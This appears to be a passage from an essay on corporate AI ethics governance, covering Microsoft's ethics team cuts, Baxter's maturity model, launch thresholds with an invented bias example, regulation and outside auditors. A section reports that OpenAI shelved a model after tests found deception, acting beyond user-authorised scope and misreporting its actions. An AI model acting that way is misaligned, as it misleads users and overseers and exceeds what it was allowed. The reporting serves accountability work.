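In 2022 the team had also written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. In testing, prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that the tool could harm artists and bring Microsoft bad publicity, and questioned OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. It suggested blocking living artists' names from prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work when someone searched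 for their name.

Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither suggestion and launched the tool in a handful of countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have made other changes, but an outsider can't tell whether those changes dealt with the problem without knowing what they were. The launch and the first cut both happened in October 2022, but the reporting doesn't link the cut to the memo.

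Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. One employee countered that losing the team left a gap in the overall design of AI products and had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

### When integration becomes dissolution

Montgomery's explanation closely resembles Salesforce's account of its own approach. In 2020 Baxter's colleague Yoav Schlesinger told Salesforce's news site that an ethical culture shifts responsibility "from one central hub to the teams building our products". Managers can use almost the same words whether they are expanding a practice or shutting it down.

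A company has integrated its ethics specialists if they still spend their time on ethics after the move and product teams still have to deal with their objections. It has dissolved the team if the specialists take up ordinary product jobs and nobody inherits their reviews, even if they all stay on the payroll. It also helps if someone outside the product group can support a specialist in a disagreement. Meta said in 2022 that most of its Responsible Innovation staff had moved to product teams, but that doesn't show whether any of these conditions were met.

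Microsoft's first cut was ambiguous by this standard. The Office of Responsible AI survived, so the company still had central rules and could claim to have put more people in product teams. But Montgomery attributed the cut to pressure to ship faster, which gives little reason to expect more careful review. The second cut removed the rest of a team whose job was to connect the rules to the products. Salesforce, by contrast, gathered scattered groups under one senior officer in 2021.

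By 2026 Microsoft had built something close to Baxter's hybrid structure. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents from across the business that meets quarterly for oversight. Leaders in each division carry out its policies, and "champions" in the product groups help with the daily work. These champions may be full-time specialists or people with another main job, a difference that would matter a great deal to a product team needing help. The council's leaders are Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, one of the executives whose demand for speed Montgomery had cited in 2022.

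Employees now answer a short set of factual questions about a new product, and the system directs them to the requirements for its level of risk. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. It also carried out more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", such as systems that could affect someone's legal status, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. In a post about its report *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft described its governance as "more tightly integrated with engineering workflows".

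Montgomery's claim that the work was "evolving" therefore looks more credible in 2026 than it did in March 2023. But the new structure doesn't show that the people he moved in 2022 kept doing ethics work, or that anyone took over the work after the last seven left. The review figures show that product teams now routinely go through a review before release, but not how often a reviewer made a team change or delay a product.

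## Metrics and launch thresholds

Baxter's third condition addresses how bad a product has to be before a reviewer stops it, which a count of reviews like Microsoft's doesn't show. She wants companies to measure the bias and harm in their AI, log the problems they have not fixed, and check what products do after release. She also wants them to set launch thresholds, the minimum scores on ethics measures that a product must reach before it is released.

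### Ethical debt and the power to block

Measurement starts in the third stage of Baxter's 2021 maturity model. A company chooses metrics for the progress of its ethics work and for the effect of biased products on its customers. It also needs a way to publish the results and incentives that reward steady improvement. But Baxter told Radical AI in 2020 that technology companies reward people for revenue, clicks and the time users spend in a product, and called these "very, very twisted incentive mechanisms". According to Stanford HAI, some of the Stanford interviewees suggested an "ethics champion" bonus for teams that make a product less biased or abandon one with a serious problem.

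Problems from an earlier release go into a log of what Baxter calls ethical debt. The term comes from technical debt, the extra work engineers create for later when they choose a quick solution over a better, slower one. A company takes on ethical debt when it launches a feature that breaks its own AI principles, perhaps because nobody checked for bias, or because the team found bias and left it in. Ethical debt can cost far more to fix than technical debt, since the team may have to find new training data, retrain the model or remove the feature.

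The analogy with technical debt is imperfect because technical debt mostly slows a company's own engineers, while ethical debt harms the people a model misjudges until someone repairs it. Baxter's examples in 2020 were decisions about credit, bail and parole. Logging a problem also doesn't force anyone to fix it. Baxter writes that product and engineering teams hate spending resources on old debt, and they have to make room for it in product plans only in the last stage of her model. Until then, a log could make it easier for a team to ship a product with a known fault.

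Launch thresholds come last in the maturity model because a company can't set a minimum score before it has something to score. After retraining an AI model to reduce bias, a team compares the result with the threshold.

Baxter's chart of the four stages says that poor ethics metrics "block launch", but in the text she warns that people can manipulate metrics, so a company should not base a launch decision solely on one metric, or even a few. The people who decide should discuss the scores and understand them. The chart and the text are consistent if a poor score always stops a launch and a good score never guarantees one. But Baxter doesn't rule out executives weighing a poor score against everything else and launching anyway. If executives can waive the threshold, it is only advice, which critics say ethics teams already give.

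### An invented example

Relying on a single score is risky. Suppose, for example, that a company tests a model on 10,000 people, 200 of whom belong to a minority group.

| Group | People | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,800 | 1% | 98 |
| Minority | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1.58% | 158 |

If the company allows an overall error rate of up to 2%, the model passes. The minority suffers 38% of the errors, but it makes up only 2% of the people, too few to move the average much. The model could be wrong about 102 of the 200 people in the minority and still pass, with an overall error rate of exactly 2%.

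Suppose the company also requires the two groups' error rates to differ by no more than five percentage points. The gap here is 29 points, so the model can't launch. On its own, this rule would be easy to abuse, because a team could satisfy it by making the model worse for the majority. Raising the majority's error rate to 26% would reduce the gap to four points, but the model would be useless. With both limits, the minority's error rate could not exceed 6.9%.

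Baxter used almost the same proportion when she talked to Radical AI. She said a company may reason that a harm will reach only 2% of the population, but "it's that same two percent over and over and over again" who are harmed most. Her point holds for the model above. If five companies each released one like it, each could truthfully report an error rate below 2%. But if the errors were independent, someone in the minority would have an 83% chance of at least one wrong result, compared with about 5% for someone in the majority.

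A small fix removed a harmful bias from Salesforce's sentiment model but lowered the model's overall accuracy. A company that tracked only overall accuracy might discourage such fixes.

### Who chooses the number

The company picks the measure, sets the threshold and reports the result, and it has a commercial interest in all three. The invented model would pass the five-point rule if the company compared men with women. If the minority and the majority were each half men and half women, and sex made no difference to the error rate within either, men and women would both have an error rate of 1.58%. A small test could also miss the problem without anyone intending it. A random sample of 100 people would include about two from the minority, and if it had exactly two, there would be a 49% chance that the model got both right.

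Baxter gave a real example of this problem in an interview with Fiddler AI around early 2024. Insults vary by region, she said, so a company that wants its model to avoid offensive Spanish can't rely only on examples from Spanish speakers in the United States. It also needs data from places such as Spain, Argentina and Mexico, which is slow and very expensive to collect. A company that skipped this work could get an excellent toxicity score from a test that misses insults used in Argentina.

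Choosing the threshold is no easier. Food and medicine have limits on heavy metals and chemicals, but Baxter told Fiddler AI that nobody knows how much bias or toxicity in a dataset or model is too much. The threshold can't be zero. She writes in her maturity model that no company can claim a model is completely free of bias, and that a model that seemed to be would be overfitted, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its data and would probably do badly on new cases. The 2% and the five points in the example are therefore arbitrary, and a real company's limits would be partly arbitrary too. A company that wants to launch a product and has no scientific basis for a threshold will be tempted to pick one the product already meets.

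Sanna Ali, who led the Stanford study, told Stanford HAI that people still disagree about what fairness means, how to measure it, and how fair is fair enough. She favours formal reviews but sees a risk that product teams will treat them as box-checking, completing the steps they are willing to take and ignoring those that would require deep thought. A numerical threshold may make this worse, since a team can use a passing score to justify looking no further. Bonuses for better scores, which Baxter's model would encourage, also give people more reason to manipulate the scores.

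Some harms don't appear in a model's scores. Baxter told Radical AI that facial-recognition cameras at expensive apartment buildings point outward, at strangers, while those in public housing often point inward, at the residents. A government could use AI to pay benefits faster or to look for fraud, which she said studies had found to be rare. The error rate could be the same for both uses in each example. Her process includes the question of whether a product should exist, but at the planning stage, where the answer depends on judgement and on who has the authority to say no.

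### What Salesforce can see and what it reports

Checking products after release was harder for Salesforce than for a company that runs its own consumer app, because Salesforce couldn't see its customers' data or models. Baxter told Business Insider in 2019 that if customers used the software irresponsibly, there was "no way for us to know". A launch threshold can cover a model that Salesforce builds, but not one that a bank later trains on its own loan records with Salesforce's tools and uses to decide who gets a loan.

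Her statement predates generative AI, and Salesforce has since added checks that run while customers use its products. Baxter told Fiddler AI that the company's "trust layer" masks personal information in each prompt and screens the prompt for toxic language before it reaches the language model, then screens the answer. Paula Goldman, who leads the ethics office, said in *From Code to Conscience*, an interview from around early 2025, that such features help customers monitor and adjust their own systems. She also thought the market for AI logging and monitoring tools was still young. These checks are an improvement on 2019, but a filter for toxic language would not catch a discriminatory loan decision that is politely worded. Customers also do much of the monitoring, and a customer that profits from a biased model has little reason to report it.

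Goldman said her office also tests products with a higher potential impact on people's lives, trying to "break them before they ship". Employees from varied backgrounds look for biases and features that are hard to use. She did not say how many products the office had tested, or how many it had changed or held back as a result.

Baxter's model also has teams publish a model card at launch, which describes an AI model's training data, tests, known biases and intended uses. Salesforce had published some by 2021. Model cards help customers decide whether to buy, but they describe models that a company has released, so readers can learn little from them about what its reviews have stopped.

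To tell whether a company's thresholds affect its products, an outsider would need to know how many products it reviewed, how many it changed because of a poor score, and how many it blocked. Knowing how often executives released a product that had failed would also help. Microsoft's published figures cover only the number of reviews.

### Baxter's case for disclosure and regulation

Baxter accepts that companies should not just vouch for themselves. The remedies she proposed between 2019 and 2024 are directly relevant to the objection that companies judge their own work, though they are not replies to particular critics.

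Baxter wants companies to publish their methods and findings, including the type of bias they looked for, how they measured it, what they found and what they did about it. In 2020 she added that a company can state the level it decided was low enough for release. These disclosures would help readers see what a company did not check. If the company in the invented example wrote that it had measured an overall error of 1.58% and accepted that, a careful reader would notice that it had not compared any groups.

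But disclosure doesn't oblige a company to change its decision. In 2019 Baxter contrasted Amazon, which she never saw at AI ethics conferences, with Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had explained publicly why the company sold facial recognition to a prison but refused to sell it for police body cameras. Baxter said Microsoft at least talked about its decisions, whatever people thought of them. Critics who think companies already talk too much about ethics would consider that weak praise.

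Baxter told Fiddler AI that companies do much more testing and monitoring internally than they show to consumers, although auditors in regulated industries can probably see it. She advised corporate buyers to demand model cards and to withhold a purchase until they get proper answers. This gives a bank some leverage over Salesforce, but it gives no leverage to a person whose loan application the bank rejects.

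The outside advisers in Baxter's model could tell a company that it had chosen a bad measure but, unlike a board of directors, could not make it choose another. In July 2024 she told Tech Brew that most boards don't know what a responsible AI practice needs. She recommended that directors hear from security, privacy, user research and ethics staff, and read model cards or impact assessments before they meet. This would at least show the scores to people with the power to act on them.

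Baxter has also worked extensively on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When she read a draft during the public comment period, she told the agency that if a motivated expert like her couldn't use it, nobody else could. She became the framework's first fellow from outside academia, an unpaid role for which NIST had to create a new job code. By mid-2024 she was about to start a third year at NIST, on a programme for testing and evaluating AI.

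She told Fiddler AI that she was biased in the framework's favour, and that she liked it because it is about process and doesn't draw a line between good and bad. She thinks a good process makes harm less likely, though it can't rule it out, and that a company that avoids harm despite a bad process is just lucky. Focusing on process is sensible when nobody knows where the line should go, but it leaves the decision with the company. A firm could follow the framework conscientiously, discover the 29-point gap, document it, and decide that it was acceptable.

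Regulation could take that decision away from the firm, and Baxter has supported it. In 2020 she said it was always better if people did the right thing without a law, but that agreed rules protecting everyone were a better solution. She welcomed an Illinois law restricting AI in hiring and local limits on facial recognition. By 2024 she was arguing for rules for each sector, written by regulators who know medicine, transport or employment. She also pointed out that some existing laws apply to AI, since the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had said it would pursue biased hiring decisions whether a person or an AI made them. She told Fiddler AI that customers can have an effect by refusing to use irresponsible products, but that "it's not sufficient".

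This counts against the charge that her work exists to ward off regulation, though how much is harder to judge, because a company gives up little by supporting regulation in general. She was more guarded about a specific bill, California's proposed AI safety law SB 1047. She told Tech Brew that she loved its boldness but thought its wording needed to be more specific and its requirements needed "fine-tuning". She was also working more and more with Salesforce's government affairs team. Her objections may have been sound, but people outside the company can't easily separate her advice to lawmakers from her employer's interests.

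### A model that OpenAI held back

The clearest recent case of an internal test stopping a release concerns AI safety more broadly, rather than the work on bias that makes up most of Baxter's model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was due in October and was expected to appear in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex.

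Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and one on reporting what it had done. OpenAI had also described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, where alignment means roughly that a model does what its developers and users intend.

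This is good evidence that a company can let a test stop a major product, even weeks before launch. The comparison with the earlier model also suggests a way around Baxter's problem that nobody knows what level is safe. A company can require a new model to be no worse than the one it replaces, without deciding how much harm is acceptable. But such a rule allows whatever harm the old model was already doing.

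OpenAI also had commercial reasons to care about these failures. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product for almost everyone who pays for it. By contrast, the model in the invented example might suit 9,800 people very well, and the other 200 would have far less influence on sales. The political timing may also have mattered. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, when the industry faced new pressure to be accountable. None of this makes the decision insincere, but it was probably easier than blocking a profitable product for harming a small minority.

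### Outside auditors

If the main weakness of an internal threshold is that the company reports its own score, an outside auditor is an obvious remedy. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire one by the end of the year. Salesforce is not in the group. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, each of the six companies will also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 it will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

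An auditor with access to the test data could break an overall error rate down by group in an afternoon, and could check whether a company had moved its threshold after seeing the results. But these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company will hire its own auditor, and if it also writes its own minimum standards, the auditor may only confirm that the company met them. The planned controls are also meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and an auditor assigned to check that would have little reason to examine how a model treats 200 people in 10,000.
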